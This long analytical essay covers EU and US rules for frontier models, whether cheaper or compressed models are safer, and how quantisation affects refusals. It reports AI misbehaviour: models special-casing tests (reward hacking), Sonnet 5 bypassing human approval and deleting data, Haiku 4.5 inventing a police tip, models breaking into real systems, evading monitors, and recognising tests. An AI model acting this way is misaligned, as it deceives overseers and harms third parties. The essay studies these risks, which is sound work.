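Most models that are close to their reference will need either the margin of error or the exception for minor increases, because the condition on scores is very strict if taken literally. If two models are equally capable and their scores on nine independent tests differ only by chance, the new model will score lower on all nine about once in 512 comparisons (2⁹ = 512).

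The safety margin has the opposite effect. If two models each get 50 of 100 questions right, their true success rates could easily differ by 14 percentage points either way. A company that took the margin seriously would either want the new model to score well below the reference or use a much longer test.

A lower score may also reflect a weaker attempt to bring out the model's ability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under the Code and Californian law, sensibly treats a single measurement of a frontier model's capabilities as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. If both scores are lower bounds, the model with the lower score could still be more capable. The comparison is convincing only if the testers tried equally hard with both models.

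Samwald and colleagues list rapid operation and the ability to run many copies in parallel as possible sources of systemic risk. A faster, cheaper candidate will usually differ from its reference in both respects. A company using the provision ought to explain why the difference doesn't matter, since a benchmark that scores one attempt at a time doesn't measure what an attacker could do in forty attempts.

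### What common benchmarks measure

The condition on scores is only as good as the benchmarks a company chooses. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined six widely known benchmarks with 194,955 questions in total. It used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to decide which of 13 capabilities and nine propensities from the Code each question tested (the final version of the Code has 14 and ten). On a sample of 597 questions that experts also classified, the model agreed well with the experts, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect).

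The benchmarks mostly tested whether models get facts right. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested the tendency to make things up, and 31.2% tested reliability, though a question can count towards both. Prandi and colleagues also worked out which capabilities and propensities contribute to each of the Code's four main risks.

| Risk | Classifications linked to the risk | Those that concern the dangerous ability itself |
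|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 642 on persuasion or deception |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3,396 | 17 on weapons-related ability |
| Cyberattacks | 1,595 | 31 on offensive hacking |
| Loss of control over AI | 844 | 5 on autonomy, none on evading oversight |

No question tested self-replication or the ability to do AI research either. The large number for manipulation is misleading because nearly all of it comes from questions about factual errors and social bias. Prandi and colleagues call it 88.2% coverage, but they got that figure by adding up classifications, and one question can have several.

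The very small numbers are also uncertain. At a rate of 17 in 194,955, a sample of 597 questions would contain about 0.05 weapons questions on average, so the check against experts shows almost nothing about how well Gemini recognises them. The choice of benchmarks matters even more. Prandi and colleagues left out coding and mathematics tests, and none of the six benchmarks is a specialist test of dangerous ability like the virology tests Anthropic uses. The study therefore shows that a candidate could match its reference on thousands of familiar questions without anyone learning much about weapons or hacking, but not that developers lack suitable tests. The Code requires benchmarks to be relevant, which should prevent developers from relying on such a match if somebody checks that they comply.

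### Enforcement so far

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and refusing a request for information is itself an offence (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

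The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their safety duties. In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the Office had asked about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of model use. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, connects the requests to incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems. The companies had already volunteered documents, which the Office found insufficient.

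No company is publicly known to have used the "similarly safe" provision, but this is weak evidence that none has, because companies justify its use to the AI Office in a confidential report and don't need to publish a summary for a model that qualifies. METR (2025) expected companies to want the provision, since its template for a safety framework has a section on similarly safe models.

Under this provision, signatories have to justify the comparison to the Office and keep track of their key decisions in case it asks. Martino Lena's complaint that developers don't have to disclose their decisions about what counts as a conclusive evaluation or when to stop testing is therefore only partly right here. Checking what signatories submit is harder. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which three civil society groups told EU leaders that the most demanding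 duties depend on developers' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify evaluation results. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* adds that developers' biological evaluations are hard to compare because their methods and baselines differ. This is less of a problem when one company compares two of its own models, if it tests both the same way.

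### What American law leaves out

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no category for similarly safe models. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework for these models. When it releases a new one, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment. The law doesn't prescribe the tests, so a company could write into its framework that any model scoring below an older one gets only automated tests, and it would comply by following that framework.

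New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also applies to large developers with more than $500 million in revenue and requires published safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The main practical difference is the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California.

Both laws start from the amount of computation used in training, so it matters how they treat modified models. California counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, so a quantised copy of a frontier model is still a frontier model. Its developer needs a new report only if the copy is "substantially modified", a term the law doesn't define. Distillation, however, produces a new model. If a developer spends 3 × 10²⁶ operations on a large model and 2 × 10²⁵ on a small one that learns from its outputs,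 the small one appears to fall outside the law. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this gap by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. The state later rewrote the Act to follow California's more closely, so a distilled model's status there may now depend on the same count of operations.

The small model in that example would be above the European threshold. The AI Act also counts the computing used to generate synthetic training data, which would include the computing the large model used to produce examples. Samwald and colleagues require a developer that modifies a released model to update its report if the change materially undermines the case that the risks are acceptable. Under the Commission's guidelines, a customer who modifies somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification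 uses more than a third of the original training compute. Quantisation uses almost no compute, so the retailer that downloads and compresses an open-weight model has no duty under these rules to check whether the model's safeguards still work.

The American threshold leaves out many models that aren't derived from other models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, which let developers get more from the same amount of computing. SB 53 doesn't require developers to report on models below the threshold, though Anthropic publishes system cards for its own anyway.

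Smaller models are especially likely to fall below the training-compute thresholds. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per training token. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would therefore take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the European threshold and about an eighth of the American one.

A compute threshold lets developers know roughly where a model will fall before they train it, and it spares small companies a costly assessment. It is a reasonable way to decide who has to look closely at a model's risks, if officials keep it up to date. The EU can also designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk based on what it can do. California has no such power, but its Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definition of a frontier model.

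## Is a less capable model a safer one?

Compute thresholds and reference models both rest on the idea that a less capable model can do less harm. For some kinds of harm this is true almost by definition, since a model that can't find flaws in a web browser can't help anyone exploit them. But a model with access to a customer's mailbox or server might also do something harmful that nobody asked for, and its size is a poor guide to that risk.

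The expected harm from unwanted actions is roughly a product of three quantities:

expected harm = number of runs × chance of a harmful action per run × average damage per harmful action

Lower capability mainly reduces the damage a model does when it misbehaves, because a less skilful model has fewer ways to do something serious and is worse at hiding it. The chance of misbehaviour on each run depends on the model's propensities, which come from its training and don't necessarily weaken when its abilities do. The number of runs depends largely on the price.

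Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 behaved better than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, on most measures. Yet it rated the risk of misalignment, where a model acts against the intentions of its developer and users, as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models, probably because Sonnet 5 is more capable. Weaker models can be safer for the same reason. On LinuxArena, which tests whether a model can damage a software system without a monitor noticing, the monitors caught Sonnet 5 every time it succeeded in doing damage. Mythos Preview, an earlier model from Anthropic's most capable line, evaded them far more often.

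Weaker models also do harm by getting things wrong. A wrong answer about a drug dose can hurt a patient whatever the model's propensities are. On a test of factual recall, Sonnet 5 answered 26.5% of the questions incorrectly, compared with 20.9% for Mythos 5, even though Sonnet 5 declined to answer far more of them. Anthropic suspects that a problem in Sonnet 5's training run explains part of this.

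### Misbehaviour by model size

Anthropic's main test of propensity is an automated audit, in which one model simulates the users and software that another model interacts with and tries to draw out bad behaviour. For Haiku 4.5, Anthropic used Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor and scored 830 transcripts for traits such as deceiving users, cooperating with misuse and resisting replacement. Haiku 4.5 had the lowest overall rate of misaligned behaviour that the company had measured, slightly below Sonnet 4.5's and below the larger Opus 4.1's.

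Anthropic was confident that Haiku 4.5 improved on most of its earlier models, but not that it was better than Sonnet 4.5. Haiku 4.5 showed clear signs of suspecting a test in 9% of the transcripts, more than three times the rate for Opus 4.1. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, that may explain some of Haiku 4.5's lead over Opus 4.1.

Haiku 4.5 did worse than Sonnet 4.5 on one narrower kind of misbehaviour, called special-casing. Programmers test code by running it on known inputs, and a model special-cases when it writes code that recognises those inputs and returns the expected answers. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task without really doing it. Anthropic measured reward hacking in four ways.

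| Model | Special-cased hard problems | Failed hidden tests on those problems | Cheated on impossible tasks | Cheated on impossible tasks when told not to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 6% | 3% | 30% | 23% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | 1% | 53% | 20% |
| Opus 4.1 | 14% | 7% | 80% | 45% |
| Opus 4 | 16% | 6% | 85% | 30% |
| Haiku 3.5 | 60% | 38% | 33% | 5% |

Haiku 4.5 special-cased six times as often as Sonnet 4.5, but it cheated much less on tasks with no honest solution. Anthropic found the two models about equal across the whole set. Haiku 3.5, the oldest and weakest of the five, was by far the worst on the hard problems and the best on impossible tasks when told not to cheat. A customer could not rely on a model's size to predict how it would rank in these figures.

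Telling the models not to cheat cut Sonnet 4.5's cheating rate on impossible tasks by more than half and Haiku 4.5's by about a quarter. A customer switching from Sonnet 4.5 to Haiku 4.5 would see less cheating on such tasks if their prompts don't forbid it, but about the same amount or slightly more if their prompts already do.

Anthropic picked the hard problems partly because earlier models, including Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, had cheated on them, which raises those two models' cheating scores. This doesn't affect the comparison between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. The hidden tests also partly measure capability, not just the propensity to cheat. A model fails them if its code passes the visible tests but not some altered versions, and a weak programmer could write such code without cheating. The 6% and 1% are better evidence of cheating because they come from a classifier, a program trained to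 recognise it.

Anthropic ran about 2,900 audit sessions per model and found the smaller Sonnet 5 somewhat less aligned overall than Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Sonnet 5 noticeably tended to bypass human approval, for example by creating subordinate agents to approve its work, or by deleting information after someone had asked it to confirm first. During training it also overwrote a collaborator's bug fix without checking, on the grounds that the changes weren't "real".

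On MASK, however, Sonnet 5 contradicted its stated beliefs under pressure 3.1% of the time, compared with 6.1% for Opus 4.8 and 8.6% for Mythos 5. It refused malicious coding requests slightly more often than Mythos 5 and slightly less often than Opus 4.8.

Haiku 4.5 may have done better than Opus 4.1 because it is newer, since developers improve their training methods between releases. But Sonnet 5 was newer than Opus 4.8 and did worse in the audit. A small model trained on a larger one's outputs may also have picked up some of its behaviour. To find out whether a switch makes misbehaviour more likely, a customer has to compare the two models on the behaviour in question.

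### Resistance to prompt injection

Among the latest Claude models, attacks using hidden instructions succeeded about seven times as often against the smaller Haiku 5.5 as against Opus 5.5. But a few months earlier, Sonnet 5 had resisted such attacks at least as well as larger models in several settings. The table shows the share of individual attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned before acting and did not have the extra protections in Anthropic's products.

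| Setting | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing the web | 0.93% | 31.5% | 29.7% |
| Writing code | 0.31% | 7.03% | 0.45% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 2.25% | 7.14% | 0.82% |

Professional attackers had ten attempts in each of 129 browsing test environments. Without Anthropic's filters, they got through at least once in nine environments against Sonnet 5, 71 against Mythos 5 and 81 against Opus 4.8. A customer who moved an unfiltered browsing agent from Opus 4.8 to the cheaper Sonnet 5 would therefore have made it much safer. With the filters on, the difference almost vanished, and the attackers got through once against Opus 4.8 and never against the other two.

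That advantage depended on the setting. Anthropic and Gray Swan also ran a week-long contest in which experts attacked anonymous models in 11 new scenarios covering coding, computer use and other software tools. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 tied, with 0.19% of attacks succeeding against each. The rate was 3.08% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 6.66% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from Google's faster and cheaper line. Results differed much more between developers than between Anthropic's two models, though Anthropic co-hosted the contest and published the results.

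A year earlier, the results for Haiku 4.5 were mixed. Anthropic reported the share of attacks that each model resisted:

| Setting | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer, no filters | 72.2% | 78.0% | not available |
| Operating a computer, with filters | 92.4% | 82.6% | not available |
| Email, chat and shared documents | 92.5% | 92.0% | 95.5% |
| Running commands | 93.4% | 96.0% | 91.6% |

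Without filters, Haiku 4.5 was worse than Sonnet 4.5 at resisting attacks while operating a computer, but it was better once both had filters. The protections around a model can therefore matter more than the choice of model when a customer compares two products. The old Haiku 3.5 resisted attacks best when working with email and documents, perhaps partly because it was less capable. Anthropic counted an attack as successful only if the model left its assigned task to follow the hidden instructions. A model that couldn't work out how to follow them would therefore count as having resisted, and that kind of resistance would disappear as models became more capable.

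Changing a model's reasoning setting can also raise or lower the risk of a successful injection attack. Turning reasoning off raised the attack success rate from 2.25% to 6.04% for Sonnet 5 operating a computer, but lowered it from 31.5% to 17.8% for Opus 4.8 in the browser. A customer who saves money by making the same model reason less should therefore repeat the injection tests at the new setting.

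These results also go out of date. In October 2025, Haiku 4.5 was among the best of 25 model variants on Gray Swan's older benchmark. Attackers usually got through to the same model on the newer benchmark that Anthropic used for Haiku 5.5, which was built from attacks people devised for a later competition. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. A customer deciding whether to stay with an old small model should test it against current attacks instead of relying on the results from its release.

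### More copies and fewer people watching

A cheaper model will usually do more work. Anthropic recommended Haiku 4.5 for jobs in which several copies work in parallel. At a fortieth of Opus 5.5's price, Haiku 5.5 could do forty times as many tasks of the same length on a fixed budget. It would then have to misbehave a fortieth as often per task to keep the number of incidents the same. Few companies will spend the whole saving on extra work, but many will find new uses for a model at that price. Lower prices also bring in users who couldn't afford the model before, including some who write careless instructions and some who intend harm.

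People also watch cheap work less closely. If someone paid $30 an hour spends two minutes checking a task, the check costs $1, which is much easier to justify when the task costs $2 to run than when it costs two cents. The cheapest agents will therefore tend to go unsupervised unless the customer deliberately keeps people in charge of the riskier actions.

Copies of a model share its weaknesses, so they can fail at the same time. As Anthropic points out, a single malicious instruction on a public webpage can compromise any agent that reads it. If a company runs a thousand copies of a model that is vulnerable to the attack, and a hundred of them read the page, all hundred could fail on the same afternoon, even if the average failure rate over the year is tiny. Agents that work together can also learn to cheat from one another.

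Low prices also help with safety, because a customer can afford to have a second cheap model check each action, or to run many more tests before switching models. Whether total harm rises depends on how the customer spends the savings, and the developer doesn't know that when it publishes a rate of harm per task.

### The false murder tip

On July 18, 2026, Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had assigned the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One of the pages was on a police site about unsolved murders and had a form for witnesses.

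Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which Haiku 4.5 wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page didn't describe the killer. Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't prohibited filling in forms.

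The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found it in its test logs on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. On October 7 the company told the police, who called the delay unacceptable. Two days later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described this and other cases and put the real-world impact at "minimal". The company also turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

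Anthropic attributes most of the cases in its report to persistence, in which a model that can't complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. The police tip looks different because no restriction blocked the model. It had a form to fill in and no true information to put in it, so it made some up. No attacker was involved, and a customer could easily write instructions with the same gap.

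This one event showed that a failure can happen, that the precautions in place didn't prevent it, and how long Anthropic could take to notice. It is much weaker evidence of how often Haiku 4.5 does this sort of thing, because estimating a rate requires knowing the number of pages on which the model could have done something similar. Even with that number, the estimate would be imprecise. If there had been 10,000 such pages, the estimated rate would be one false submission in 10,000, with a 95% confidence interval from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800.

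The tip is also weak evidence that Haiku 4.5 is worse than a larger model. Suppose a developer does 90% of its bulk browsing with a small model because it is cheap, and its small and large models misbehave at the same rate. The first incident then has a 90% chance of involving the small model.

Larger models have done worse things. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and Mythos 5 was running without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 35%), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. This rate comes from a hacking exercise without those safeguards,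 so a customer can't use it to predict how Mythos 5 would behave when sorting invoices.

Searching more transcripts doesn't necessarily give a better measure of how often incidents occur. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It later found the fourth, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6, in a batch that the search had missed, and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged and found no other case as serious.

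Three cases in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,600 times lower, but mostly because it includes many transcripts in which the model had no opportunity to break into anything. In all four cases, a configuration mistake had connected the model to the internet, although its instructions said it was in a simulation. A useful rate would count only the runs with that mistake or a similar one.

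### What a passed alignment test is worth

Developers test models in invented situations that might elicit bad behaviour, so that they can learn about propensities before an incident occurs. Anthropic's agentic misalignment suite has three families of scenarios, in which a model can blackmail someone, attempt a murder or frame a person for financial crimes. Haiku 4.5 behaved well almost every time, and Anthropic said misunderstandings might explain the few exceptions. But the company declined to treat these results as assurance that the model was safe.

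Anthropic's reason was that Haiku 4.5 often said, in all three families, that it seemed to be in a test. The suite also consisted of many similar versions of the same three stories. Anthropic therefore expected that the model had recognised the test in many runs where it didn't mention it. A bad result would still have worried the company. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why it is reasonable to count failures but not passes.

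Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is unsafe, and that safe models pass the test 99% of the time. If unsafe models recognise the test and behave well, they might pass 90% of the time. The chance that a model is unsafe after it passes is then

(0.05 × 0.90) ÷ (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 4.6%.

The pass has hardly changed the estimate. If the test were realistic enough that unsafe models passed only 20% of the time, the same calculation would give 1.1%. All these numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows how often unsafe models pass.

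| Pass rate of unsafe models | Chance of being unsafe after a pass | Chance of being unsafe after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.6% | 34% |
| 20% | 1.1% | 81% |

Even on the poor test, a failure raises the chance that the model is unsafe from 5% to 34%, because unsafe models fail ten times as often as safe ones. A pass is only weak evidence of safety, because unsafe models pass nearly as often as safe ones.

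However, a failure is less informative for a weak model. If a safe but confused small model fails 5% of the time instead of 1%, a failure on the poor test raises the chance that the model is unsafe to only about 10%. Testers then have to read the failed transcripts to find out whether the model misunderstood the situation, as Anthropic did with Haiku 4.5.

More tests of the same kind may add almost no evidence. Ten passes on the poor test would lower the chance to about 2% if the results were independent, but an unsafe model that recognises one version of the blackmail story will probably recognise the other nine.

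Haiku 4.5 voiced suspicion in 9% of audit transcripts, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so this rate is only a minimum. It would be tolerable if the model had believed the remaining scenarios were real. Suppose an unsafe model always passes the tests it recognises and passes 20% of the others. If it recognises 9% of them, it passes 27% overall, and a pass still lowers the chance that it is unsafe to 1.4%. If it recognises 90%, it passes 92% overall, and a pass lowers that chance only to 4.7%.

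Sonnet 5 voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 6% of its audit transcripts, significantly more than earlier models in the same audit. (Haiku 4.5's 9% came from an older audit with different scenarios.) Anthropic also looked for signs that Sonnet 5 recognized tests without saying so. It recorded the model's internal activity on prompts that described a test and on matching prompts that didn't, then looked for the same difference in other transcripts. It also asked the model directly how likely each transcript was to be artificial. Sonnet 5 could tell fully invented conversations from real use by both methods. It was about as aware as the larger Mythos 5 on the internal measure, but less aware according to its direct ratings.

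Recognising a test only spoils it if the model then behaves differently. Anthropic has so far seen modest effects on behaviour, though it still called the level of awareness "concerningly high". The modest effects are good evidence about Sonnet 5 as it is, but weaker evidence about an unsafe model, which would have more reason to behave differently under observation. One version of Sonnet 5, with its refusal training removed, suspected that a biology task was a safety test and considered giving a superficial answer, but decided to do the task properly.

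Anthropic thought it very unlikely that evaluation awareness was hiding an urgent problem in Haiku 4.5. It had examined the internal workings of Sonnet 4.5, a similar model, with encouraging results, and Sonnet 4.5 had behaved well in real use. Haiku 4.5 was also somewhat less capable. Anthropic therefore did not examine Haiku 4.5's internals and reserved that work for more capable models.

This resembles the reference-model argument, but the inference is weaker. Lower general capability is a reason to expect a model to be worse than its reference at designing a virus, but not to expect it to be less inclined to cheat, as the special-casing results show. The argument has to rest on similar training, which is a sensible but imperfect guide, and on the limited damage a weaker model could do.

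Tests can also become more realistic. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on its original blackmail scenarios, and a 2026 follow-up looks at less dramatic misconduct, such as altering records, hiding a code change or mislabelling a transcript. For Sonnet 5, the company built some audit scenarios from real work sessions. These were indistinguishable from the real sessions on the internal measure, though still partly distinguishable by the model's own ratings. But developers have few real records of a model with the opportunity to do something catastrophic, so for those situations they still depend largely on invented scenarios, the kind Sonnet 5 recognised most easily.

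## Does a compressed or distilled model behave like the original?

Some compressed models refuse far fewer harmful requests than their originals do, even though using one model's test results for another looks safest when the second is a compressed or distilled version of the first.

### How compression works

Most of a model's parameters are weights, numbers that multiply the signals passing through the network. Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits, which allows 65,536 different values. Four bits allow only 16. The simplest kind of quantisation takes a small group of weights, divides the range from the lowest to the highest into 15 equal steps, and moves each weight w to the nearest step:

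stored value = s × round((w − z) ÷ s) + z

Here s is the step size and z is the lowest value in the group. If the weights run from −0.30 to 0.45, s is 0.05, and a weight of 0.13 becomes 0.15. The file also stores s and z for every group. With 64 weights in a group and 16 bits each for s and z, a "4-bit" model takes 4.5 bits per weight.

Two popular methods, GPTQ and AWQ, run sample text through the model and adjust the rounding so that each layer's output stays close to the original's. People who run models on laptops mostly use the GGUF file format, which comes in grades such as Q4_K_M (about five bits per weight).

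Pruning removes parts of the network. Some methods delete individual weights that contribute little, some delete rows and columns of the weight matrices, and some drop whole layers.

Distillation requires a new training run, in which a smaller model (the student) learns from a larger one (the teacher). The student can learn from the teacher's text alone or from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next token, which carry more information per example.

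All three methods are designed to keep the model close to the original on average. A quantisation method that minimises the total error in a layer's output treats a small error that affects a refusal the same as one that only affects the choice between two synonyms. A student with fewer parameters than its teacher also has to be worse at something, and the training doesn't specify what.

### Flips

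Suppose that out of 1,000 tasks, a compressed model solves 40 that the original failed and fails 40 that the original solved. Its score is the same as the original's, but the results of 80 tasks have changed, and 4% of all tasks have gone from solved to failed. That matters to a customer whose staff double-check the kinds of task that the original gets wrong, because nobody is checking the 40 new failures.

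Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) introduced this measure for compressed language models in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. They tested six quantisation schemes on the Llama 2 and Yi families of chat models. Across seven benchmarks, accuracy changed by at most about two percentage points, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only 8-bit GPTQ caused almost no flips. When they pruned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, flips rose almost linearly with the number of layers removed, while accuracy barely changed. The models with many flips also did worse in open-ended conversations, which multiple-choice accuracy doesn't measure.

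Dutta and colleagues attribute the near balance of gains and losses to differences in the model's confidence. Rounding slightly changes the probabilities of the options, and the answer changes only if the top two were already close. They are closer, on average, when the model is wrong, so wrong answers change more often. This offsets the fact that a random change of answer on a four-option question is more likely to spoil a right answer than to fix a wrong one. In a 4-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, 5.0% of the right answers changed on one benchmark, compared with 13.2% of the wrong ones.

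Suppose such a model originally gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. About 30 right answers become wrong. About 53 wrong answers change, and if a third of those become right, the model gains 18 right answers. The score falls by only 1.2 points, although 4.8% of the answers switched between right and wrong. In practice, somewhat more than a third of the changed wrong answers become right, so the score falls even less.

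Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured how often the most likely next token changed in 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models. The rate was nearly equal to the total variation distance between the predictions of the original and the copy, with a median ratio of 1.05. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in the probabilities the two models give to each token. Developers more often report KL divergence, which is harder to compare across reports. When two compression methods had been measured on different models and texts, KL divergence made the one that changed more tokens look closer to its original in 11% of cases, compared with 1% for total variation.

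A small change per token adds up over a reply. If 3% of token choices change independently, a 100-token reply has about a 5% chance of coming out the same (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Most of that rewording is harmless, so a count of changed answers needs a baseline. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that even 8-bit copies of three small models flipped the verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts in a safety test, although the overall rate of harmful replies did not change significantly. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes a stricter method by Blagojevich and Sunderland, which attributes to compression only the flips beyond those caused by restarting the software, changing the engine or grouping requests differently.

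### Refusals

Quantising a model can make it much less likely to refuse harmful requests without lowering the quality of its ordinary answers. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 versions of six models with up to about seven billion parameters. In nine versions, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while the main quality score held steady or improved. Seven of those nine were among the 11 versions made with AWQ or GPTQ at four bits.

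The quality score measured how closely a reply resembled a reference answer, which is a fairly weak test. In the worst case, a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, the score rose by eight points as refusals fell sharply. A customer who checked for any large change, not only for declines, would have noticed this, but would have missed the 4-bit versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, whose quality scores moved by less than 1.5 points while refusals fell by 12 to 23 points. In the less compressed GGUF versions, from about five bits upwards, the refusal rate as judged by another model never changed by more than three points.

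Kaya found that rounding a model to 4 bits can make it refuse more or less often. On a test of how easily refusals break down, Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content 24.2% of the time at 4 bits, up from 18.0%. Human labels gave a larger increase, but with a wide margin of error. Llama-3.2-3B became more cautious. It complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, which try to talk a model out of refusing, down from 45.0%. But it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change on either test, and neither did any of the 8-bit models.

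Kaya then shuffled the rounding errors, so that the weights changed by the same amount overall but in a different pattern. On average, the shuffled errors had almost no effect on refusals. Half of the real error, in its original pattern, made Llama-3.2-3B comply 5.8 points less often. The effect therefore came from the particular pattern of errors that one piece of software produced. Q4_K_M, made with different software, did not change refusals in either Qwen2.5-3B or Llama-3.2-3B. The difference in software may explain why Kadadekar saw Llama-3.2-3B refuse over 20 points less often at four bits while Kaya saw it refuse more often, though the two also used different prompts.

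The best compression method for one model can be the worst for another. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) gave 1,067 difficult questions to two models compressed in several ways. The table shows the share of replies that a third model judged safe. This third model agreed with human raters 92% of the time.

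| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QUIP#, 4 bits | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| QUIP#, 2 bits | 84.3% | 70.1% |

QUIK was harmless for Llama but was the worst of the 4-bit methods for Mistral. Human raters confirmed the Llama result, judging 90.8% of the QUIK version's replies safe, compared with 90.6% of the original's. The figure for the 2-bit QUIP# version was only 78.8%, partly because more of its replies were gibberish.

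All of these models are small. Dutta and colleagues found that larger models usually flip fewer answers, so a compressed flagship model may well behave more like the original, but it still needs to be tested.

### Truthfulness, languages and long documents

Most models compressed to four bits can still distinguish true statements from false ones. In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) asked compressed models to mark statements as true or false. On simple factual statements, Llama-3.1-8B scored 97.2% before compression and 95.1% or 96.8% at four bits, depending on the compression method. Two 2-bit versions scored 85.1% and 68.5%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 dropped only from 98.0% to 97.2% at two bits.

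Compressing Qwen2.5-14B to four bits with AWQ lowered its score from 91.8% to 73.7% on statements that joined two claims with "and", but by only about two points on simple statements. An average over statement types would have hidden this drop, which was one of the worst 4-bit results. Compressing the same model with GPTQ lowered neither score. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, Llama-3.1-8B lost about two points at four bits and seven or eight at two bits. Fu and colleagues also found that compressed models gave many false answers when the prompt told them to lie, but this is weak evidence against compression because uncompressed models can be led to lie in the same way.

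Compression hurts performance more on long documents. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, tested five Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with between seven and 72 billion parameters. Some tasks required finding a fact hidden in a text of up to 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. Two 8-bit methods lowered scores by less than one point on average across all tasks. The three 4-bit methods lowered them by 1.8, 2.7 and 6.9 points, and the losses on the fact-finding tasks grew as the documents got longer.

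The average of 6.9 points came from BNB-nf4, the default 4-bit method in some widely used software, and covers a very wide range of results. On a multilingual retrieval test, Llama-3.1-70B lost 59 points with this method, while Qwen-2.5-72B gained 0.6. The two models are almost the same size, but a customer who had read only the Qwen result would have had no warning of the Llama loss. Even with 8-bit compression, using GPTQ, Llama-3.1-70B lost 11 points on a test of reasoning about whole books, though not on the retrieval tests.

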